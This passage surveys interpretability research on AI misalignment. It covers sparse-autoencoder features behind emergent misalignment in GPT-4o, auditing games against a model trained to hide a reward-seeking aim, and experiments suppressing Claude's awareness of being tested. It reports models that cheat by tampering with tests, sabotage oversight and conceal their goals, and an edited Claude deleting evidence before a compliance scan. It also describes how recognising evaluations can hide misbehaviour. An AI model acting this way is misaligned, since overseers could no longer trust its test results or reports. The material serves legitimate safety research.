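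Wedgwood and colleagues also built tables from two other preference datasets, PRISM and votes from LMArena, and got similar scores on a cheaper version of MT-Bench. Movva and colleagues found that preferences differ considerably between datasets, so the similar scores may mean that much of DSPA's success comes from generic improvements that most raters would like, such as less filler.

### Simpler edits and permanent ones

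Another way to combine SAEs with preference training is to learn a single multiplier for each feature:

z_i′ = s_i · z_i

Each multiplier s_i starts at 1, and training raises or lowers it. The result is one list of multipliers for the whole model, which is easier to inspect than an adapter whose edits change with every token. But a multiplier can't turn on an inactive feature or scale the same feature differently in different contexts. In an early prototype for Gemma 2 2B, the preference loss fell within about 20 training steps, but that doesn't show how the method compares with ordinary fine-tuning.

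In *Enabling Precise Topic Alignment in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Joshi, Cintas and Speakman (2025) tried to steer models towards a topic without preference data. They wrote the paper in September 2024, when few public SAEs existed. Their method scores each feature by how closely the texts that activate it resemble sample texts on the topic. It then uses the scores to change which features stay active, while keeping their original strengths. After a one-time set-up of 12 minutes, the method took 62 seconds for each new topic, compared with 334 for fine-tuning.

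The edited model's output was poor. Given "My heart is broken, so I should", a fine-tuned GPT-2 wrote about examining the heart with medical instruments, while the edited model drifted into strings of letters. Edits at layer 6 left the text further from the medical samples than no edit did. GPT-2 also wrote nonsense when it ran on the layer 6 reconstruction without any topic edit, so reconstruction error, which this method doesn't add back, probably caused much of the problem.

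All these methods need extra machinery while the model runs. Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, writes the edit into the weights instead. If c_j is the j-th number in a feature's decoder direction, every final-layer weight that reads coordinate j becomes

w′ = w · max(0, 1 − α|c_j|)

with a plus sign to strengthen the feature. For the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and α = 1, the weights on the three coordinates shrink to 40%, 20% and 100% of their former values. This weakens anything else that uses the first two coordinates as well, so it is a blunter edit than removing the direction itself.

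Flovik tested SALVE on image classifiers, not language models. Suppressing a feature for churches reduced accuracy on churches to almost zero and left the other nine classes largely unaffected. An existing method of editing weights and a temporary SAE edit did about as well. Suppressing a feature for towers made the classifier worse at recognising petrol pumps and slightly better at recognising chainsaws, effects that could not be predicted from the feature's label. A permanent edit is convenient to deploy, but users cannot switch it off, and the edited weights have no label explaining the change.

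### How transparent the result is

FSRL records its edits exactly, but the record is very long. At 95 features per token, a 300-token answer involves 28,500 changes. A few features account for many of these changes, and the adapter edits many other features only rarely. People can read through the most frequently edited features, but for the rest they have to trust a summary such as "style", which has all the problems of the feature labels it is based on.

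DSPA's record is much shorter, with at most 16 features per prompt and, by one estimate, 83 across all prompts for Gemma 2 9B. Cho and colleagues train a policy to turn up just one feature per token. Their method improved MMLU accuracy by 3.3 percentage points, but forcing the model to answer with A, B, C or D achieved all but 0.36 points of that on its own. On HarmBench, a test of refusing harmful requests, the policy scored 49.1%, compared with 48.0% for always turning up the most active feature. Knowing which feature the policy chose therefore explains little of the improvement. A version that edits several layers scored 87.1%, but its record is less readable.

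A short list of features can still be hard to interpret. The feature that DSPA most disfavours is labelled as filler phrases and requests for clarification, while the second most favoured is labelled as clarification and follow-up questions. Those labels don't show whether the preferences are for or against asking the user what they mean. Feature 10776 is labelled as illegal or harmful activities in the fine-tuned SAE, but as hedging and uncertainty in the original. Fine-tuning may have changed the feature, or at least one label may be wrong.

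Correct labels wouldn't fully solve this, because edits can combine into a change that no label describes. Suppose two features have directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). Both labels may describe the first coordinate, which the features share. Raising the first feature by 1 and lowering the second by 1 adds (0, 1.2), which changes only the second coordinate. An optimiser that can adjust thousands of features can form many such combinations, and it isn't penalised for using them.

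In FSRL, the reconstruction error can instead hide the conditions under which the adapter makes an edit. The record includes every edit, but the adapter reads the whole activation, including the part that the SAE missed. It could learn to increase flattery only when the user seems unable to check the answer, even if the SAE has no feature for that situation. The record would show more flattery on some prompts, but not what those prompts had in common. The rule would be somewhere in the adapter's weight matrix, which has about 150 million entries for the 2B model. DSPA is better in this respect because it uses prompt features to choose its edits, so the record also includes the conditions.

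Planting a preference would be a good way to test whether such records are useful. Researchers could reverse the choices for one kind of behaviour, such as vulgarity, in a preference dataset, train the feature edits on it, and give the edits to someone who doesn't know which behaviour was reversed. The record would be useful if that person could identify the reversal from the features alone, and did so more reliably than someone who only read the model's answers.

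## Emergent misalignment in GPT-4o: features as diagnosis and remedy

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on one narrow fault can unintentionally change its general behavior. They trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model from 2024, on 6,000 coding tasks whose solutions contained security holes. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release on the study, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time and gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, versus 0% for the original model. Some answers suggested that AI should enslave humans. This effect is called emergent misalignment, and CAFT and *BLOCK-EM* tried to prevent it during training.

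*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on the experiment, notes that the misalignment did not appear when the training code was secure, or when it was insecure but the data framed it as educational. Insecure code alone therefore doesn't explain the effect, and the apparent intention behind the code seems to matter. Experts failed to predict the experiment's result in a pre-registered survey mentioned in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*.

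### Comparing features before and after fine-tuning

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and used an SAE to look for its cause. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice first suggested robbing a bank. Their misalignment score is the share of answers to 44 such prompts that a judge model classifies as malicious, illegal or unethical. In one comparison, models trained on bad advice scored 56% to 71%, and a model trained on insecure code scored 20%.

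Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on the reasoning model o3-mini when a grader rewarded wrong answers. Because a reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written answer, Wang and colleagues suspected that the model already had some representation of misaligned behaviour and that training only had to strengthen it. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes described itself as having a "bad boy persona".

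Their SAE had 2.1 million features and read the middle layer of GPT-4o. They trained it on the base model, before any chat training, because they expected the important concepts to form at that stage. The search for a cause went as follows:

1. Run the original and the fine-tuned model on the 44 prompts and average each feature's activity over all tokens.
2. Rank the features by how much their average rose, and keep the top 1,000.
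3. Add each feature's direction to the original model's activations at every token, with a length 0.4 times that of a typical activation. Keep the 40 features that cause the most misalignment.
4. For each of these, try strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 and use the highest one at which no more than 10% of answers are incoherent.
5. Subtract the directions from the misaligned models' activations and check whether the answers improve.

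The feature with the most control over misalignment, which the researchers called the "toxic persona", ranked only tenth in step 2. The next three strongest features were related to sarcasm and ranked 89th, 31st and 55th. The researchers needed the steering tests to identify these four among the thousand features.

### What the toxic persona feature explains

The feature responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Examples in OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) include German airmen joking about shooting at crowds and a man boasting of his system for seducing women. In chat conversations, the feature is most active on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character without rules, such as "Do Anything Now". When Wang and colleagues amplified the feature, GPT-4o answered like a comically evil character.

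Turning up this one feature raised the misalignment score from 0% to 57%, about as high as fine-tuning on bad advice did. But a wider set of tests shows that it didn't reproduce everything the fine-tuning had done:

| Behaviour | Toxic persona raised | Sarcasm and satire raised | Bad-advice models | Insecure-code model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment score | 57% | 38% | 56–71% | 20% |
| Recommending illegal acts | 54% | 43% | 83–96% | 14% |
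| Inventing facts | 16% | 81% | 98–100% | 68% |
| Getting facts wrong | 0% | 22% | 61–92% | 12% |

The toxic persona accounts for much of the malice but none of the factual errors, which the bad-advice models had been trained to produce. No single feature matched the full pattern of any fine-tuned model.

OpenAI reports that lowering the feature also had uneven effects, removing almost all of the misalignment caused by insecure code but not all of that caused by bad legal advice.

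The rise in the feature's activity separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the main comparison, even when measured on a single prompt. Some of this success was expected, because the researchers had found the feature by looking at models trained on insecure code and obviously wrong advice. The feature also identified the models trained on subtly wrong advice, which are a fairer test because the researchers hadn't used them to rank features.

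Wang and colleagues also found a reason why training strengthens the feature. When they turned it up in the original GPT-4o, the loss fell on all the bad-advice training sets and rose on almost all the good-advice ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice can therefore reduce the loss by strengthening this feature, even before anything else in the model has changed.

That doesn't explain why the model doesn't learn to give bad advice only about cars. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* shows that a model can learn the narrow behaviour if training also penalises it for drifting from the original model's outputs. Without that penalty, the general solution is more stable and reaches a lower loss than the narrow one.

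### Two remedies and a third

The simplest remedy was more fine-tuning. OpenAI took the model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 30 steps, using 120 examples, its misalignment score was 0%. Fine-tuning on correct health advice also corrected the misalignment, even though it came from training on insecure code.

In December 2025, OpenAI tried a different edit. Wang and colleagues had concentrated on features that rose during bad fine-tuning, whereas OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* looks at the thousand that fell most. The one that fell furthest is most active on the marker that opens each of the assistant's replies, and on web pages that explain things in a tone like ChatGPT's. Raising this "assistant persona" feature worked better than any other edit:

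| Remedy | Misalignment score afterwards | Incoherent answers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the toxic persona | Near zero after insecure code, higher after bad legal advice | Up to 10% allowed | SAE, and an edit at every token |
| Raise the assistant persona | Below 1% for every misaligned model | Below 1% | SAE, and an edit at every token |
| Fine-tune on secure code | 0% for the insecure-code model | Not given | 120 correct examples |

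By contrast, lowering the features that had become less active during fine-tuning often did little to make the original model misaligned. OpenAI concludes that these features protect against misalignment, while the toxic persona feature drives it. If so, the best edit restored a feature that fine-tuning had suppressed, and a search only for features that cause misalignment would have missed it.

The misalignment score counts malice but not mistakes, so a model could score below 1% and still give dangerous health advice in a calm, helpful tone. Training on correct answers at least addresses the mistakes directly.

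Fine-tuning is the obvious choice for a developer who only wants to fix the model. It took 120 examples and needs no SAE, whereas training this SAE took 136 billion tokens, although the SAE can be reused for other investigations of the same model. Nor does fine-tuning require editing the model's activations afterwards. OpenAI itself describes adding a single vector as a "blunt instrument" and says that strongly steered answers sometimes broke off abruptly.

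### What the feature adds when fine-tuning works

Fine-tuning only helps once someone knows that the model needs repair, and the toxic persona feature may give early warning. Wang and colleagues varied the proportion of incorrect answers in the training data. Misaligned answers appeared when about 75% of the code was insecure, or about 25% of the health advice was wrong. The feature was already noticeably more active with 5% bad data.

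A more realistic case involved models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, for instance by tampering with the tests that check their code. These models scored 0% on the main misalignment test, yet the feature had become more active. Further tests showed that they were more deceptive. A GPT-4o trained to cheat sabotaged oversight in 45.7% of the relevant scenarios, compared with 22.9% for a version trained on honest solutions. When a question required tools it didn't have, it answered anyway 17.8% of the time, up from 6.6%. The feature's increased activity had correctly signalled a problem, although the researchers also found it with ordinary behavioural tests once they chose the right ones.

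The toxic persona feature also helped identify a possible false alarm, which the misalignment score alone could not have revealed. After fine-tuning on some human-written answers and code, GPT-4o gave answers that the judge rated as misaligned, even when the training data was correct. But many other answers were garbled, and the feature was barely active. Wang and colleagues concluded that this was probably a different problem, in which a somewhat incoherent model occasionally gives a nasty answer.

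How well such a warning would work depends on how often it gives false alarms. A model with 5% bad data in its training set may still behave well, so a developer who stopped every training run in which the feature's activation rose would stop some harmless ones. Checking the training data is less disruptive than stopping a run, so a sensitive alarm is acceptable for that purpose.

Faults that nobody expects are harder to find. The researchers already knew that the model was misaligned and had prompts that showed it. When they repeated the first part of the search using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 features whose activation rose most. Someone reading those 100 might well have become suspicious. But the fine-tuning was short and narrow, so misalignment was bound to be one of the biggest changes, whereas the full training of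 a commercial model changes thousands of things at once.

The feature could also show whether a repair has fixed the underlying cause. When Wang and colleagues repaired the insecure-code model with health advice, the toxic persona feature became less active but did not return to its original level. Some of their other measures of bad behaviour also took much longer to recover than the main score, even when they used secure code for the repair. Both results suggest that a model can score 0% well before it has fully recovered. They don't show that the leftover activity is dangerous, but one could test this by training repaired models on a small amount of bad data and checking whether those with more leftover activity relapse sooner.

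*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) raises an alternative to the persona account. Harmful fine-tuning may damage the model's ability to keep different characters apart, rather than just moving the assistant towards a bad one. The paper proposes testing this by repeating the harmful training while forcing the model to preserve its original answers when it plays other characters. If the assistant still turned malicious, a shift in persona would be enough to explain the effect.

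### Tracing a bad answer to its features

A feature's activation can rise a lot during fine-tuning without causing the behaviour, and a feature that does cause it may rise too little to reach the top 1,000. The toxic persona's tenth place was an early sign of this weakness in comparing activations. The method also needs a healthy version of the same model. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) therefore uses gradients, as SHIFT does, to estimate each feature's effect on particular answers from a single model.

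They took prompts to which the model sometimes gives a good answer and sometimes a bad one. Let a be the activation at one token of the prompt, ā the average activation over many prompts, d the feature's direction, and g the gradient of the loss on the bad answer with respect to a. The feature's attribution is

δ = −(g · d)((a − ā) · d)

This approximates how much less likely the bad answer would become if the amount of a along d returned to its average. Suppose feature A is 3 above average but the answer is insensitive to it, so g · d is 0 and its attribution is 0. Feature B is only 0.5 above average, but its g · d is −0.4, so its attribution is 0.2. B therefore ranks above A by attribution, although A ranks higher by activity.

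Dupre la Tour and Mossing averaged this over the prompt's tokens and subtracted the same quantity for the good answer. The prompt and its activations are the same for both answers, so the result depends on which answer each active feature promotes.

They used 35 pairs of answers to test the method on a model trained to give wrong health information. They then steered the 100 features with the highest attribution difference and the 100 whose activity differed most from their activity in an aligned model. More features in the first group could increase or reduce misalignment, and their average effect was larger. The same was true for a second model, which sometimes wrongly endorsed a user's beliefs. The researchers expect the gap to widen after broader training, where more features change for unrelated reasons.

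The method is an approximation that assumes the gradient stays roughly constant between a and the average. It also ignores the SAE's encoder, so it can credit a feature that is inactive in the SAE. Because it uses only the prompt, it will also miss a feature that activates midway through the answer. The steering tests guard against false positives but can't recover features that the ranking left out.

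Surprisingly, the same feature ranked first for both models. It responds to angry political argument and promotes words like "outrage" and "unacceptable". Raising it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%, more than any other feature in either group. This complicates the persona explanation, since a feature for inflammatory writing doesn't obviously represent a character. Misalignment and undesirable endorsement may share a cause inside the model. Or the feature may simply make answers so extreme that they fail almost any test of good behaviour.

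### Llama, Qwen and later replications

GPT-4o's weights and OpenAI's SAE are not public, so replications in open models matter. *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025) describes a partial replication by a researcher in Anthropic's fellowship programme, who had started the work before OpenAI published. The researcher studied versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B fine-tuned on bad medical advice, using SAEs with 131,072 features.

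This study took the average change in activation just before the model begins its answer and looked for the features whose directions were most similar to it, rather than comparing feature activities. From the top 200, the researcher selected ten per model that seemed relevant to misalignment. One Llama feature responds to jailbreaks where the user asks for an evil character. Another responds to opposites in general and to "AntiGPT" jailbreaks, where the user tells the model to do the opposite of what it normally would. Qwen had features for sarcasm, cruelty and fictional villains.

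Ablating the ten features at one layer made misaligned answers much less common without making the text incoherent, but some misalignment remained. This may be because the ten directions capture only a small part of the overall change. For Llama, their cosine similarities with that change range from 0.079 to 0.134. If the directions were perpendicular to each other, together they would make up only about 11% of the change's squared length. *BLOCK-EM* reports the same problem during training, when misalignment came back through features that its penalty didn't cover.

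In Llama, the ten features also rose when the model was trained on *good* medical advice, though less than with bad advice. This complicates using them as an early warning, and OpenAI's clean separation between aligned and misaligned models may not carry over to smaller models and SAEs.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., August 2026) reported a fuller replication in four open-weight models. Bad fine-tuning raised features for jailbreak characters, sarcasm, deception and manipulation. It lowered features related to safety and the assistant's identity, as OpenAI had found in GPT-4o. Raising a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models, and steering could return misaligned models almost to normal. The team also searched a million web documents from an open pre-training collection for text associated with these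 features and found recurring stories about villains and domination, which fits the theory that models acquire such personas before fine-tuning.

### Directions found without an SAE

An SAE may be unnecessary if the aim is only to increase or reduce misalignment. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) subtracted a misaligned model's mean activations on aligned answers from its mean activations on misaligned answers. Adding the resulting vector to the normal chat model caused misalignment, and ablating it from the misaligned model restored good behaviour. They report that a vector from one version of Qwen-14B also reduced misalignment in versions trained on other data and with larger LoRA adapters.

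Even so, there doesn't seem to be a single direction for misalignment. When the same team caused misalignment with the smallest possible LoRA adapter, the direction it learned had a cosine similarity of only 0.04 with their main one, although the two had similar effects later in the network. A difference in means can also pick up whatever else distinguishes the two sets of answers. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) computes such a direction from 50 pairs of answers and warns that it may partly reflect their content or style.

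Anthropic's *Persona vectors* further reduces the need for examples by starting from a written definition of a trait, such as "evil" or "sycophancy", and finding its direction automatically. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this method, too, as a difference in means. Researchers can subtract the vector to suppress the trait, or track it to see whether a model's personality is shifting. This provides the remedy and much of the early warning with a small fraction of the compute an SAE requires.

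An SAE is also not needed to show that the personas existed before the fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts a set of persona directions before producing any misaligned model, then tests their role against random sets of the same size. This is stricter than OpenAI's procedure, because OpenAI used an SAE trained before the fine-tuning but chose the features afterwards.

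Wang and colleagues say that SAEs helped them make progress faster than simpler methods did, but give no measured comparison. SAEs plausibly helped by suggesting what to look for. Three of the four features with the most control over GPT-4o's misalignment were about sarcasm, which is a less obvious guess than an "evil" vector for someone worried about a malicious model. The SAE also distinguished between kinds of bad training. Training on obviously wrong advice activated sarcasm features and led to more absurd answers, while training on subtly wrong advice activated a feature for understatement, which responds to fiction that plays down how serious something is.

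## Safety audits of Claude: edits as a test

Before releasing a model, researchers can suppress a feature for a single experiment to test whether the model's good behaviour depends on it. Users never talk to the edited model, so side effects don't reach them, but they can still invalidate the conclusion. Anthropic ran this kind of test on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, after an exercise earlier that year had tested whether auditors could find a planted problem.

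### A model with a planted aim

For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude to get high scores from reward models, which rate a language model's answers during RLHF. They taught Claude about 52 invented biases of reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in any recipe, and then trained it to hide its aim when questioned. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* describes the exercise, drawing on interviews with two of the researchers.

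Four teams who didn't know the aim tried to discover it. Three had the model's weights and a sample of its training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only send the model messages through an API, and it failed.

The SAEs provided features that activated when the model was acting on its hidden aim, even in reply to innocent questions. But the successful teams also had access to training data, which the fourth team lacked, so the result doesn't show how much the SAEs mattered. The SAE also had an advantage because it was trained on data that included the documents about the invented biases.

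Some methods that don't read activations had limited success. The model had been trained to keep its biases secret only on the assistant's side of the conversation, so the researchers asked it to write the user's next message. In 1.2% of samples, this revealed something about the biases. Having the model continue a third-person text about the assistant did so in 11.4%. Both methods require control over the format of the text, which an ordinary chat window doesn't give.

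Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B. After they trained it not to confess, both of these methods almost always failed. They then used a public SAE that had not been trained on the invented documents. They added up each feature's activity at the start of the assistant's replies and examined the 20 features with the highest totals.

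One of these, feature 30277, fires when the model gives a country's population in parentheses, writes needless decimals, recommends a film or urges the user to vote. It also fires on the documents that describe these biases. A feature that links such unrelated behaviors is a good clue, but the researchers already knew what they were looking for. In the original Llama model, the feature responds mainly to chemistry and technology, so a label based on ordinary text would have misled an auditor. Sheshadri and colleagues say they don't know whether the feature would have helped an auditor. Ablating it would be a stronger test, because if the film recommendations and the decimals disappeared together, they would probably have a common cause.

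### How much features help an auditor

Human teams can play this game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that can replay it many times. A single agent found the hidden aim in 13% of attempts, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and a tool for searching the training data were key to the agents' success. However, Anthropic had developed the agents on the same game, so they might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

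A larger comparison was less favourable to SAEs. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and guessed its hidden behaviour up to ten times. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool, which used a second model to write many varied openings for the target model to continue, raised this to 58.0% without access to activations. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model.

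The SAE tool did help in individual cases. One model quietly argued against AI regulation, and with some versions of that model, the agent never discovered this through conversation alone. When the agent used the SAE tool, it received a list that included features for "AI governance and oversight" and "regulatory frameworks", and then asked the right questions. More often, as Sheshadri and colleagues explain, the agent couldn't tell which features in a long list were relevant.

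The SAE tool listed the features active on 50 generic prompts, so it could easily miss a behaviour that appears only in special circumstances. The agent could read the features but not edit them. Editing them would have let it check a suspicion directly.

### Why good test results may not be enough

The Sonnet 4.5 audit dealt with a different problem. The model behaved well in safety tests, but it often recognised them as tests, and models that say they are in a test rarely do anything harmful. Suppose a model treats a share q of the test prompts as tests, misbehaves at rate r_T on those, and misbehaves at rate r_R on prompts it takes to be real. Then

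observed rate = q · r_T + (1 − q) · r_R

Developers mostly want to know r_R, because users' requests are real. If q is 95%, r_T is zero and r_R is 10%, the observed rate is only 0.5%. A run of 100 prompts would then show no misbehaviour about three times in five.

Discarding every transcript in which the model mentions a test can leave few or none to examine. In Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the model mentioned a test on all 50 prompts that gave it an opportunity to sabotage research, so no transcripts would remain. It also mentioned a test on more than 80% of 100 "honeypot" prompts, which tempt the model to do something wrong for its own benefit. Even if the 20 or fewer remaining transcripts showed no misbehaviour, the true rate could still be about 14%. The model might also have recognised some of those as tests without mentioning it.

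Telling the model that the situation is real doesn't solve this, since the model may not believe it, and a test might well include the same statement. More realistic scenarios should lower q, but the outputs alone don't show by how much.

Anthropic got some evidence of unspoken recognition by comparing the token scores (logits) of Sonnet 4.5 with those of an earlier model and exaggerating the difference:

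amplified = new + α · (new − old)

With α = 1, the amplified model mentioned tests more often and sooner, including in a scenario where Sonnet 4.5 had not. This suggests that Sonnet 4.5 had already recognized the test without saying so, but it doesn't show whether that recognition caused its good behavior. To find out, researchers have to keep the prompt the same and change only how the model interprets it, which requires editing its activations.

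### Which representations Anthropic suppressed

Anthropic's researchers took a version of the model from partway through post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and trained an SAE on its middle layer. They then compared feature activity in an early version of the model and the final one. Several features for fake or fictional material were among the ten whose activity rose most on the misalignment tests, but feature activity hardly changed on ordinary documents.

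The researchers chose 14 directions to suppress, one at a time:

| How they found the direction | What it appears to represent |
|---|---|
| SAE features that rose during training | Fake or suspicious content; invented people and things; text that looks machine-written; AI safety and the rationalist movement |
| SAE features found by other means | Surreal things; fantasy stories; hypothetical cases; illusions and the imagination; being tested or taught a lesson by God or fate; life inside a dream or simulation |
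| Pairs of contrasting prompts, without an SAE | Fictional versus real scenario; hypothetical versus current situation; testing versus conversation; testing versus no description |

For the last group, they ran the model on pairs of short texts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario", and subtracted one text's activations at the final token from the other's. They found some of the features in the second group by looking for SAE directions close to the resulting vectors.

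The edit subtracted a fixed amount of the direction at every token. Unlike ablation, this can make the amount negative. If an activation contains 2 units of "fictional scenario" and the edit subtracts 6, the model continues from −4, a value it may never reach in ordinary use. The edit then pushes the model towards "this is real", which goes further than removing its suspicion but is still a reasonable way to find out what it would do outside a test.

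### What happened to its behaviour

All 14 edits made the model mention tests less often on the honeypot prompts, and some also made it misbehave:

| Test | Mentioned the test, no edit | Misbehaved, no edit | Misbehaved, with one direction suppressed | Claude Sonnet 4, no edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | Mostly 0–5%, at most 8–9% | About 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | At most a few percent | Over 40% |
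| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

In one honeypot scenario, the model is an assistant that has been leaking company techniques to students. A compliance scan is coming, and the model can delete the evidence without leaving a record. Without edits, Sonnet 4.5 refused. With the "testing versus conversation" direction suppressed, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. Its unedited answer hadn't mentioned a test, so this is some evidence that unspoken recognition of the test had influenced that answer.

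As a control, the researchers suppressed ten randomly chosen SAE features whose directions were the same length as the other SAE directions. These edits produced a smaller drop in mentions of tests and never caused misbehaviour. Eight or nine failures in 100 are therefore hard to attribute to chance or to the size of the edit alone. The lower figures are much weaker evidence, since 1% is a single transcript.

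The researchers also tried the edits in longer conversations run by an AI auditor, at a lower strength to keep the text coherent. Two directions, "fake or suspicious content" from the SAE and "fictional versus real scenario" from the prompt pairs, increased several kinds of worrying behaviour. In one conversation, the model trained a system on user data marked "Do Not Use" while noting that this broke the rules. In most failures, the model went along with harmful instructions or leading scenarios, and the researchers found no sign that it was pursuing a hidden goal.

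Anthropic concluded that recognising tests explains part of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour, but not all of it. Even with the worst edit, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved slightly less on the honeypots than Sonnet 4 did without an edit. If anything, this comparison favours Sonnet 4, which may also have behaved better than usual when it recognised a test. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to the edits, which suggests that later training improved its behaviour in other ways too. However, the honeypots closely resembled scenarios used in that training, so good results on them may not carry over to unfamiliar situations.

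### Other explanations for the change

In the formula, the edit is supposed to lower q and leave r_R unchanged. If it also impairs the model's judgement, r_R rises and the model looks worse than it is. If some recognition survives the edit, q stays above zero and the model looks better than it is. An 8% failure rate could mean that r_R is 8% and the edit removed all recognition, or that r_R is 16% and the edit removed half of it. Impaired judgement caused by the edit could also account for the whole 8%.

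The random features make general damage a less likely explanation, but they don't rule it out. The researchers matched the random features' length to that of the SAE directions, not to that of the vectors from prompt pairs, which varied in length. A random feature may also have nothing to do with the scenario. A stricter control would suppress features that are just as active on the honeypots but concern something else, such as business email.

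Anthropic points out that the model deleted the files without discussing whether it should, which is unusual, and that the edit may have weakened its reasoning. The researchers excluded garbled transcripts, but readable text does not show that reasoning is intact. Phi-3 Mini, when edited, lost much of its ability in mathematics without starting to refuse the questions. Ordinary ability tests at the same edit strength would help check for this.

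Another possibility is that a direction combines recognition of tests with something moral. Anthropic considers this unlikely, because the prompt pairs don't mention good or bad behaviour and the passages that activate the features show no sign of it. This argument is weaker for the "fake or suspicious content" feature, which promotes the words "fraud" and "suspicious" as well as "fake". Suppressing it could make the model less likely to notice wrongdoing, whether or not it treats the situation as a test. The model that used the forbidden data still identified this as breaking a rule, which counts against the explanation in that case, but one transcript isn't enough to rule it out.

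The researchers took 1,000 answers that the earlier version of the model gave without edits and excluded those that mentioned a test. In the remaining answers, the activity of the four features that had risen in training predicted misalignment better than chance, but only weakly, so these features explain only a small part of the variation in behaviour. Two other features had become less active on the honeypots during training, one for sinister "mystical" AI personas and one for jailbreaks about misaligned AIs. This suggests that some of the improvement was real, especially because such persona features have been linked to misalignment in GPT-4o.

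The absence of an effect is harder to interpret. Suppressing the directions caused no financial crimes, perhaps because the model's honesty there doesn't depend on thinking it is in a test. But the researchers may also have chosen the wrong directions or suppressed them too weakly. A fall in mentions of tests shows that an edit did something relevant, though it may have affected only the model's tendency to *say* that it is in a test. Because of feature absorption, a narrower feature such as "fictional company emails" could also have let the model keep recognising the test. Preliminary work by Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, indicates that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether it will steer behaviour. Choosing features by these connections would make a null result more informative.

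### The system cards of 2026

The audit in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, published in April 2026, still used SAE features. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of its methods, Anthropic trained an SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model and used gradients to find the features that influenced the model's actions. Their labels included "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". These features helped researchers interpret episodes in which the model covered up what it had done.

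Anthropic also used features to monitor training. *Section 4b* of the same summary describes an automated system that regularly sampled transcripts from reinforcement learning and flagged some of them using features for concepts such as deception, reward hacking and distress. Monitoring only requires a feature to be active at the right time, whether or not editing it would change anything.

Anthropic continued the suppression test with less reliance on SAEs. For Mythos Preview, it derived test-awareness vectors from contrasting prompts and again suppressed them to see whether behaviour changed, as Yalvaçer describes in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*. When it did the same with Claude Opus 4.7 later that month, deceptive behaviour increased. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, suppressing either SAE features or contrast-based vectors had affected behaviour, so a pair of contrasting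 sentences may be enough once researchers know which concept to suppress. The SAE was more useful for identifying that concept, because it showed which concepts had grown stronger in training.

The Mythos Preview audit also used a tool that describes activations in ordinary sentences, an approach that Anthropic's interpretability team has since made a priority. These descriptions are easier to read than a list of features, but, like feature labels, they can be plausible without identifying what caused the behaviour.

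Later cards suggest that the problem remains. In its summary for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this had only modestly affected its behaviour so far. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5, released in June, had significant awareness of tests and didn't always mention it.

By November, the card for Mythos 5.2 included a score based on reading the model's internals. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each audit transcript, and a judge model rates from 1 to 10 how much awareness of the test shaped the model's behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the LessWrong user cheema reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or higher, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that the card gives little or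 no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changes the model's behaviour.

The objection is good, because a judge's opinion that awareness shaped a choice is still an interpretation of activations that nobody changed. The 43% could be mostly cases where the model was more careful than usual, or cases where it took more risks because it thought nothing was at stake. Rerunning those transcripts with the awareness suppressed, and comparing the results with those from random directions of the same length, would help distinguish the two.

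## What Google DeepMind and Anthropic concluded from their own tests

Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope, the set of SAEs used in many of the experiments on Gemma, and Anthropic has used SAEs to audit its own commercial models. Both have since moved much of their interpretability research away from trying to fully explain how a model works, which is the goal SAEs were meant to serve. DeepMind began this shift after SAEs performed worse in a test than a method that needs much less compute.

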